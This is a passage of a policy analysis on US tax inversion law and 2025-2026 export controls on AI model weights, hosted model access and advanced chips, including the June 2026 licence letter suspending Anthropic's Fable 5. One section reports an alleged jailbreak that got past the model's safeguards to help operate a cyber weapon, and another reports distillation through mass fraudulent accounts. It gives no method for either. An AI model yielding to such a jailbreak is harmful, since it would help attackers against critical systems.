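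A government that wanted to keep AI developers from leaving could copy the ownership rules more easily than the rate cut. Congress could lower the corporate tax rate to make the United States more attractive and still collect 21 percent. But relaxing a control on model weights to keep a developer at home would give up some of the security the control was meant to provide.

### Companies moving back to the United States

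By 2026 some companies were considering moving to the United States. Herzfeld (2026) wrote in *Inverting the Tax Landscape* that the situation that had led to inversions had since "flipped on its head". Hollender and colleagues list the permanent rate cuts among the reasons to move, along with easier access to US investors and a place in stock indexes that exclude foreign companies.

An international agreement added another incentive. Many countries had adopted a 15 percent minimum tax on large multinationals, and in early 2026 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, agreed to exempt American businesses from key parts of it. Bloomberg Tax's *Global Tax Deal Boosts US Allure for Companies Weighing a Move* (2026) reported that other governments had feared such an exemption would lead their own companies to move to the United States. Tax advisers confirmed that foreign groups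 were discussing such moves. Some American multinationals were bringing patents and other intangible assets back to the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Bringing It Home* (2026).

In April 2026 the oil services company Weatherford proposed such a move, which would take its parent company from Ireland to Texas. Its operational headquarters has been in Houston for more than two decades, according to KeyFacts Energy's *Weatherford Announces Proposal to Redomesticate to the United States* (2026), but its parent was Swiss and then Irish. In a letter to shareholders, Weatherford (2026) estimated that the move would save $20 million to $30 million a year. At least 60 percent of the saving would come from existing tax benefits that it could not fully use under an Irish parent, and about 25 percent from deducting all the interest on its bonds. Most of the rest would come from no longer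 complying with Irish and European rules as well as American ones.

The estimated saving is about what Stanley Works expected from leaving the United States in 2002, before adjusting for inflation. Weatherford also had trouble persuading its shareholders. Irish law required 75 percent of the votes, and two influential firms that advise investors, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, recommended voting against the move, partly because shareholders would have weaker rights. In July the company called new meetings and named Delaware as the destination instead of Texas. Weatherford's *News Releases* (2026) report that shareholders approved the move on September 3.

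Returning to the US can be expensive. Hollender and colleagues warn that shareholders may owe tax when a foreign parent merges into a new US one, much as they did when companies inverted. The group also becomes subject to US taxes on its worldwide income. These costs may explain why advisers describe many more companies considering a return than completing one.

The end of the inversion wave kept parent companies in the United States but left much of the underlying tax avoidance in place, because a company with a US parent can still shift its profits abroad. Drucker and Freedman (2026) reviewed the securities filings of nearly 500 companies for the *New York Times* article *Trump Clears Way for Corporate Tax Dodge Hidden in the Fine Print*. They found that companies had avoided at least $40 billion in income taxes since the start of 2025 by attributing earnings to places such as Bermuda and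 Cyprus, often through subsidiaries with no employees, offices or customers there.

### The stricter test that Congress never passed

Since 2014, presidents and members of Congress have repeatedly proposed broadening section 7874. The Obama administration's budgets for fiscal years 2015 through 2017 would have dropped the 60 percent threshold and lowered the 80 percent threshold to 50. Under a test based on where managers ran the company, the section could also have covered mergers below 50 percent.

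Marples and Gravelle trace similar bills through three Congresses between 2017 and 2021. Most would have treated the parent as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it or if it was managed and controlled primarily in the United States. The Biden administration's fiscal year 2022 budget combined the two tests in the same way.

The latest version, which Representative Lloyd Doggett introduced in February 2026, adds a condition to the management test. According to congress.wiki's *Stop Corporate Inversions Act of 2026* (2026), a company managed in the United States would count as American only if it also had significant business there, with a threshold of 25 percent. The table compares the bill with current law for a merged group that does little business in its parent's country.

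| Old shareholders' stake (percent) | Where managers run the group | Share of business in the US (percent) | Section 7874 | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Ireland | 40 | Foreign, with penalties | American |
| 56 | United States | 40 | Foreign | American |
| 45 | United States | 40 | Foreign | American |
| 45 | United States | 10 | Foreign | Foreign |
| 45 | Ireland | 40 | Foreign | Foreign |

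The ownership part of the bill would have covered Pfizer's merger with Allergan without any special rule on serial acquisitions, because Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56 percent of the merged company. It would also leave companies less room to manipulate the calculation, because a US company can get below 80 percent by merging with a foreign company a little more than a quarter of its size, but needs one as large as itself to reach 50 percent.

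A company could still avoid the ownership test by selling itself to a larger foreign buyer. The management test would catch those takeovers in which American executives kept running the group from the United States. Medtronic kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota after it became Irish, and Mylan, a drug company that moved its legal home to the Netherlands, kept its own in Pennsylvania, as Reuters noted in 2017. Under a management test, companies like these would have to move their senior executives abroad to remain foreign. Avi-Yonah predicted in 2002 that executives would refuse to go. If he was wrong, the United States would lose headquarters jobs that section 7874 lets companies keep there.

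Several of the earlier bills would also have raised taxes on US multinationals' foreign income. Marples and Gravelle point out that such changes might make stricter anti-inversion rules necessary, because having a US parent would become more expensive again.

Doggett's bill would apply to deals completed after May 8, 2014, and to tax years ending after that date. It could therefore reclassify companies that had been legally foreign for more than a decade, including Burger King's parent, unless they qualified for the exception for real business abroad. The bill has not advanced since he introduced it.

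## US controls on model weights in 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department tried twice in 2025 and 2026 to control advanced AI models through export law, which can restrict a file or its recipient regardless of which company made the file. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced models. A letter in June 2026 went further and covered any foreign person's access to two of Anthropic's models. Under either control, a US developer would have gained very little by moving under a foreign parent company and could have faced more restrictions.

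### The threshold for controlled weights

The Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering the "parameters" of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined parameters as any values a model learns during training, including its weights. Fine-tuning and other later training counted toward the operation count, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

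The Bureau treated computing power as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It left models below the threshold uncontrolled because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had similar models.

The threshold could also rise. Let C be the number of operations a developer used to train a closed model, and let P be the number it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. The rule controlled the closed model's weights only if

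C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ P

Suppose the most powerful published model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The rule would exempt a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and control one trained with 5 × 10²⁶. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model's weights when a stronger model was free to download. A developer anywhere in the world, including China, could therefore loosen the US control by publishing a powerful model. In January 2025 the Bureau knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

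### The exemption for published weights

The rule exempted published weights, however powerful the model. The Bureau judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now. Independent researchers could use open models to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products such as translation apps. Officials planned to keep monitoring the risks.

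The exemption also covered modified versions of published models if the additional training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of P, whichever was higher. With P at 3 × 10²⁶, a developer could use up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a published model further before the control applied to the new weights.

A developer could therefore escape the control without relocating, by publishing its weights. This would be expensive for a company that sells access to a closed model, because customers could run the model without paying for it. It would also be worse for national security than most relocations, because every government and criminal group the rule was meant to exclude could download a copy. An anti-inversion rule would not help, because the company's owners and home country would not change.

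### Where the recipient's headquarters mattered

The rule's exception to the licence requirement covered companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners. The 18 included Ireland, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, all of which had attracted inverted companies. They did not include Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Panama or Singapore.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a company could use the exception only if its headquarters and its ultimate parent were both in listed countries. Part of the regulation refers to a headquarters "or" an ultimate parent in a listed country, which might suggest that either was enough. The bureau had already used a similar test in its rules on chips. The company also had to store the weights securely, and could not keep them in Macau or a group of countries of concern that includes China.

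The table shows how the rule would have treated a company that wanted to send controlled weights to its own secure data centre abroad, assuming the company and its ultimate parent had the same headquarters.

| Company's headquarters | Location of the data centre | Treatment of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Singapore | No licence needed |
| Britain | Singapore | No licence needed |
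| Singapore | Singapore | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Singapore | Britain | Licence needed, normally refused |
| United States | China | Licence needed, normally refused |

A British company could store the weights in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean company needed one to store them in Britain. A US developer had no reason to move its headquarters to Britain, because it already qualified for the exception, and it would have lost the exception by moving to Singapore. Only companies from unlisted countries could gain by moving. A Singaporean developer, for example, could have qualified by moving its headquarters and its ultimate parent to Britain, which the Bureau trusted to prevent diversion.

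Moving only on paper would probably not have changed whether a US developer qualified for the exception. If the developer had put a Bermudian parent over itself and kept its executives in San Francisco, as in the early tax inversions, its headquarters would arguably still have been in the United States. The exception also did not depend on share ownership, which section 7874 tests.

The Diffusion Rule's treatment of staff also depended on where a company was based. The rule waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries. A developer that moved its whole headquarters to Singapore, which was not listed, could have lost the waiver for foreign staff who stayed in San Francisco. A separate US subsidiary might have kept the waiver for its staff, because the wording seems to require only that the employer or its parent be headquartered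 in a listed country.

The Bureau also warned cloud companies about customers from unlisted countries. If such a customer wanted to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. The warning covered US subsidiaries of foreign groups. So a US developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would have faced new questions from its American cloud provider, even if it kept training its models in Virginia.

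### Weights trained abroad

A developer might have tried to avoid the rule by training its next model in another country, so that the weights never crossed the US border. The Bureau anticipated this with a "foreign direct product rule", a type of provision that extends US export law to foreign goods made with US technology. It applied if two conditions held:

- The model met the definition in entry 4E091.
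- The developer trained it abroad on advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to US export law.

Weights trained abroad on chips made directly with US technology needed the same licences as weights trained in California, wherever they went next and whatever the developer's nationality. The rule still applied if the model was later fine-tuned on other chips. The Bureau had found that many foreign developers were using such chips, so this provision would have covered much of the advanced training done outside the United States.

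But the rule restricted the transfer of weights, not their possession. A developer that trained a model in Singapore, kept the weights there and sold access online might not have needed a licence for the weights, although it would probably have needed one for the chips.

The Bureau deliberately added no restrictions in the rule on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A US company could therefore serve customers in Singapore from a data centre in Virginia without a licence. This removed much of the commercial reason to send weights abroad, and therefore much of the reason to leave the US. US developers could still have wanted servers closer to foreign customers, but the exception allowed that in most countries.

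### A rule that the government did not enforce

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13 the Commerce Department, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department as saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau said it would formalize the rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later. Until then, it told its officials not to enforce the rule.

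Lawyers have since described the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that the Bureau rescinded it in May 2025. Mayer Brown, writing on June 30, 2026, referred to a policy of non-enforcement, which suggests that the rule had not been formally repealed by then. Either way, no developer had to get a licence under entry 4E091, and the provision on weights trained abroad went unenforced.

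### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before it exported its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, sent them from one foreign country to another, or released them to any foreign person. The models had been available without export restrictions until then.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without a public comment period. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming specific customers. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

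The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

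The letter restricted access by foreign persons, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice. Within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Mayer Brown reports that two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could then provide the model to a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The requirement on Fable remained.

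On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. In a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return on July 1.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a customer in Toronto sends Fable a question, the customer receives an answer but the model's weights stay on the server. Lawyers disagree about whether this means Anthropic has exported anything.

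The Harvard Law Review essay argues that letting a foreign person use Fable is probably not a deemed export. Under the export regulations, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable user receives text and, unlike an Anthropic employee who works with the weights, learns nothing directly about the model's weights, architecture or code.

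The government's earlier guidance supports this argument. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions widely, and they were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacked this power. The bill is only modest evidence of this, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

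The government might reply that access to a model could amount to a release of the technology if it lets a foreign developer copy the model's abilities through "distillation". In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports.

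The comparison weakens the distillation argument but doesn't refute it. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically, so the risk isn't just theoretical. Distillation requires a very large number of queries, though, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on every foreign customer.

Rozenshtein raises the possibility that the controlled technology is the model's output. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain other items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Instructions for such an attack might qualify, and a user who reads them has clearly received them. However, the letter named the models and not any type of output, and it did not specify which controlled items the outputs would help someone develop. Rozenshtein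 writes that to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep dangerous answers from foreign users, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless makes the broader case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, such as an advanced AI model. This is a good argument for controlling the model, but it doesn't settle whether a customer who sees only the model's answers has received the model.

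The letter's stated legal basis also fit its requirement poorly. The Commerce Department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia, but applied the requirement to foreigners everywhere. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but found no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement.

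On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The company also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions. The government withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the episode did not settle the question.

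The objections to controlling hosted access look stronger than the case for it, at least under the law as it stood in June 2026. The case for controlling the weights is much better. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But a control limited to weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak, and not ordinary users of Fable, who never receive the weights.

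### Voluntary cooperation with the government

The letter came ten days after a June 2 executive order that created a voluntary mechanism for AI companies to work with the government on releasing advanced models. According to Mayer Brown, another developer used this approach on June 26. The developer showed the government its new models' capabilities before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

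A company that objects to a voluntary arrangement can decline to take part, so in principle it need not leave the country. But if Sacks's account is right, the June 12 letter had shown what the Commerce Department could do to a company that refused a request. A developer might then cooperate mainly to avoid a similar letter. The letter's doubtful legal basis would matter less, because few companies could withstand shutting down their best model while a court considered whether the letter was lawful.

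Mayer Brown suggested that the Bureau could replace company-specific letters with a published control that places models with certain technical features in a temporary category of the control list. Every developer would then know which abilities worried the government. Like entry 4E091, the control would apply to a model regardless of who owned it.

### What Anthropic could have gained by moving

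The June letter made no exception for companies from allied countries, so moving the company's headquarters would not have removed the licence requirement, though not every part of a relocation would have had the same effect.

A new Irish parent would have made Anthropic's position worse. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, "foreign person" includes any entity not incorporated in the United States, as well as people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents. Export law, like tax law, depends here on where a company is incorporated, but an Irish parent would have been a foreign recipient, and Anthropic would have needed a licence to give it the models.

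Moving the servers to Dublin would also have required a licence. If a copy of the model was already there, the letter covered sending it on to another country or transferring it within Ireland. Foreign employees would have remained foreign persons wherever they worked. An American researcher who moved to London would not have become a foreign person, but would still have needed a licence to take the model there.

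Better identity checks could have helped the company more. If it could have verified its customers' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans while it disputed the order, though its foreign customers would still have lost access.

A developer would have had more to gain by leaving before it trained a model than afterward. The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it would not have applied to a new model that a foreign company trained abroad. The Commerce Department could have sent another letter, but only if US export law covered the new model. The Diffusion Rule would have covered a model trained on US-controlled chips, but the government was not enforcing the rule. Section 7874 has a similar gap for businesses that start abroad.

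### Calls to leave the United States

The order gave AI developers an obvious reason to consider leaving the United States, but Anthropic did not urge them to, and its June 12 statement did not propose moving any part of the company abroad. In the statement, Anthropic said it disagreed with the order, would comply with it and was trying to restore access. It also warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

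Anthropic asked instead for domestic legislation that would let the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay earlier that month that, according to Rozenshtein, called for such a power and for protection against political favoritism.

Lawyers who criticized the order did not advise companies to leave either. Mayer Brown offered to help its clients deal with the government, and Just Security called for public guidance on the threat and what a company had to do to address it. It also reported speculation that the administration was singling Anthropic out, since the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Developers who came to believe this might want to leave even if the controls were narrow, because they would worry more about future letters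 than about the current one.

Individual researchers could also leave. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting control on weights would make it very difficult for US developers to hire the foreign talent they depend on. A foreign researcher who cannot work with the best models in San Francisco may take a job with a developer elsewhere, and neither an ownership test nor a headquarters test would cover that move.

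## Chip export rules that look to the parent company's headquarters

US export law already has look-through rules, but they apply to chips rather than model weights. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model, and the Commerce Department has been tightening its limits on supplying them to Chinese companies since October 2022. Those companies have tried to get around the limits by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries or renting them from operators abroad. The department's attempts to stop them give some idea of how well a look-through rule for AI developers might work.

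### How the headquarters test works

Exporters need a US licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company that has its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the chips are going. The same applies to Macau and to the other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from November, restates and extends this test.

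Suppose a company in Hangzhou owns a subsidiary in Singapore, which owns a data centre business in the Netherlands. Nvidia would need a licence to deliver chips to the Dutch business, even though the chips would never leave an allied country. The headquarters test would not require a licence for a Dutch-owned competitor. Adding another holding company would make no difference, because the test depends on where the parent company at the top is headquartered.

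The test also doesn't depend on where the parent is chartered. Alibaba's parent company is chartered in the Cayman Islands and headquartered in Hangzhou, so it would be a Cayman company under the US tax code's definition but is Chinese under the export test. A Chinese company could therefore gain little from a naked inversion, which changes the charter and leaves the executives where they are.

A company that counts as Chinese needs a licence but may still get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. The government can therefore loosen the control without changing which companies need a licence.

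### The guidance of June 2026

Around June 1, 2026, the Bureau confirmed in published guidance that the headquarters test applied to the newest chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which dates the guidance to May 31, reports that a gap in enforcement might have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

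Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that lawyers mostly agreed with the officials that the guidance clarified existing law, because foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms already faced the restriction. The Chinese government criticized the guidance anyway.

The AI Diffusion Rule may explain the confusion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), parts of that rule had written the Bureau's earlier guidance into the regulations. When the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied. A seller with a large order from a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia had an obvious reason to interpret the law as allowing the sale.

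### The 50 percent affiliates rule

The Commerce Department also restricts exports to companies on its Entity List. A listed company can try to avoid the restriction by ordering through a subsidiary with a different name. On September 30, 2025, the department published a rule that extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed entities.

Suppose a listed company in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of company A in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of company B in the Netherlands. Whether the restriction extends to company B depends on how officials count ownership. They could multiply the stakes along the chain, or they could check each link separately and treat any company that meets the ownership threshold as listed itself.

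| Company | Stake held by the company above it (percent) | Listed company's stake, multiplied (percent) | Restricted if officials multiply | Restricted if officials check each link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Singapore | 60 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| B, Netherlands | 60 | 36 | No | Yes |
| C, Germany | 40 | 14.4 | No | No |

The Treasury Department checks each link in the ownership chain under a similar rule in its financial sanctions. That method is stricter, and it suits a rule about control because a company that owns 60 percent of A can direct how A votes its majority stake in B. Multiplying the percentages along the chain would let a listed company escape the rule by adding layers of ownership.

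The affiliates rule differs from the headquarters test in two ways. It applies to whatever products the listing covers, not just chips, and it depends on whether a company's owners are listed rather than on the country where its parent is headquartered. A Dutch subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company would need a licence for advanced chips under the headquarters test but not under the affiliates rule.

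The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for one year on November 10, 2025. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule has not been repealed but has no effect.

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as part of the two countries' trade truce. China made a matching concession. In April 2025 it had barred exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 16 US entities, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that it suspended those controls for another two months from November 10. Section 7874 is harder to concede in a negotiation because it is a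 statute that the Treasury cannot suspend.

American companies also have reasons to oppose strict export rules. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon 2026) reports that Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2022. During the Cold War, leading technology firms depended on government contracts and research money, so they had little interest in fighting export controls. The federal government paid for 65 percent of US research and development in 1960 but only 19 percent in 2024. Bloomfield and Gordon propose tax credits for industries that lose foreign sales, to give companies less reason to lobby against the controls. They acknowledge the objection that this would be a handout to some of the world's richest companies.

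### Renting chips in South-East Asia

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it leases rather than owns. Digital Watch's *AI development by Chinese companies shifts abroad*, summarizing a *Financial Times* report, describes how Alibaba and ByteDance moved some of their training to data centres in South-East Asia, where they leased servers from non-Chinese operators. The trend reportedly accelerated after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. DeepSeek kept training in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions. None of the companies commented publicly, and Reuters could not verify the report.

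The headquarters test did not clearly prevent a Chinese company from renting computing time on chips in Malaysia. A Malaysian operator that buys the chips and keeps them in its own building is the recipient of the export, and its parent is not Chinese. The Chinese customer receives only computing time. Similarly, a customer can use a hosted AI model while the weights stay on the developer's server.

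Bloomfield and Gordon write that dropping the Diffusion Rule helped leading Chinese AI companies use billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips through the cloud. They also note that recent Chinese models trailed American ones by only a few months, though the rented chips were just one of several possible causes of the small gap.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 applies the headquarters test to a data centre's customers as well as its owner. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. The Commerce Department acted at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, whose staff wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry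 and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

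Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer. That is 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold. If the operator instead rents the developer 500 chips in each of two data centres, the chips count together only if the data centres are "linked", meaning that they share resources and balance work as one system. The total is then 15.8 million TPP, which requires a licence. A developer could still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to use them for a single large training run, because the chips in such a run must constantly exchange data.

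The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving the chips needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster describes a "see-through" provision that keeps US chips under the rule after a manufacturer builds them into foreign equipment. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future exports.

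The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed, because it did not consider them the same kind of security threat. It reviews other applications case by case.

The Bureau described the rule as a logical extension of the headquarters test. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "significant but contestable". If the earlier law already prohibited those arrangements, companies could face penalties for deals they believed were lawful. The Bureau put the rule into effect without waiting for comments, which it will accept until January 19, 2027. The Treasury could not lawfully do the same with its 2016 rule on serial acquisitions.

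The rule depends on what the exporter or operator knows about its customers. It requires "robust" checks on them, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A Chinese developer that rents through a Thai reseller with hidden owners would defeat the rule's purpose, but the operator might not know about it.

### Licences for five countries

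The same rule generally requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Bureau also threatened other consequences, such as import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that Singapore's government responded by studying the measure and its impact.

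Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files certain reports. An American AI developer can now equip its Malaysian subsidiary's data centre without a licence. If the developer moved its parent company and headquarters to Dublin, the subsidiary would have an Irish ultimate parent and lose the exemption. The developer could still apply for a licence, but it would have given up an advantage over competitors that stayed in the United States.

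The rule also settled the uncertainty about the Diffusion Rule's status by formally rescinding most of it, including its control on model weights. The United States now has broader controls on Chinese companies' use of chips, but no general export control on model weights.

### Megaspeed

Four days after the remote-access rule took effect, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The best known was Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore. Exporters now need a licence to sell these companies anything covered by US export regulations. Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the government will probably refuse to grant one.

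US officials suspected Megaspeed of helping move restricted Nvidia chips to China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any had occurred. According to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Megaspeed has said its business was lawful. American and Singaporean investigations are continuing.

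The listing took a long time. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that officials opened their investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list the next month, 17 months before the government acted. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, recounts press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau, and then delayed the listing for months. The listing could not affect chips that Megaspeed had already received.

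A headquarters test does not treat a company like Megaspeed as Chinese if its headquarters and ultimate parent are really in Singapore, however many Chinese customers it has. The remote-access rule now covers those customers if they rent enough computing power. An operator that secretly ships chips to China is already breaking the law, but officials need inspections and sales records to catch it.

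One of the other listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Apex already needed a licence for advanced chips because of where its parent is headquartered, so the listing mainly extends the licence requirement to other American products. The listing doesn't restrict Alibaba or its other subsidiaries. Even if the affiliates rule were in force, it would extend the listing only to companies that Apex owns.

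### Buying access to American models

Chinese companies can also buy access to American AI models instead of buying chips. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, citing a *Financial Times* investigation). The Pentagon had put all three parent companies on its "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

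The sales were legal because, as Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) explains, the 1260H list restricts the Defense Department's own purchases, and export law did not restrict AI services to these companies' subsidiaries. The headquarters test would have required a licence to send the same subsidiaries advanced chips. The affiliates rule would not have filled this gap on its own, because the 1260H list is separate from the Entity List.

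Developers have therefore set their own policies. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but bans distillation. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, where it says it can enforce its protections. In June it suspended API users connected to Alibaba because it suspected distillation. Anthropic, which also limits access in China and Hong Kong, told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange nearly 29 million messages with Claude. That averages fewer than 1,200 per account, which may help explain why such activity is hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

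The Atlantic Council compares these sales with the spyware trade. Its study of spyware companies from 1992 to 2024 found that they regularly set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export controls. For example, after the Israeli company QuaDream came under export controls, it used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The Council concludes that controls based on named companies and countries will always lag behind the market. It recommends tracking owners, resellers and key employees instead, and suggests expanding the affiliates rule.

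This argument is strong against lists of names, as the 1260H list shows, but weaker against the headquarters test, which covers a new subsidiary from the day its parent creates it. The government had not applied that test to AI services, so the Singapore sales were not a failure of the test.

### What stronger enforcement might change

Rhodium Group compared the gap in computing power between the United States and China under two scenarios. It measured the gap by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In the "transactional" scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the enforcement scenario, it cracks down on remote access and smuggling and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

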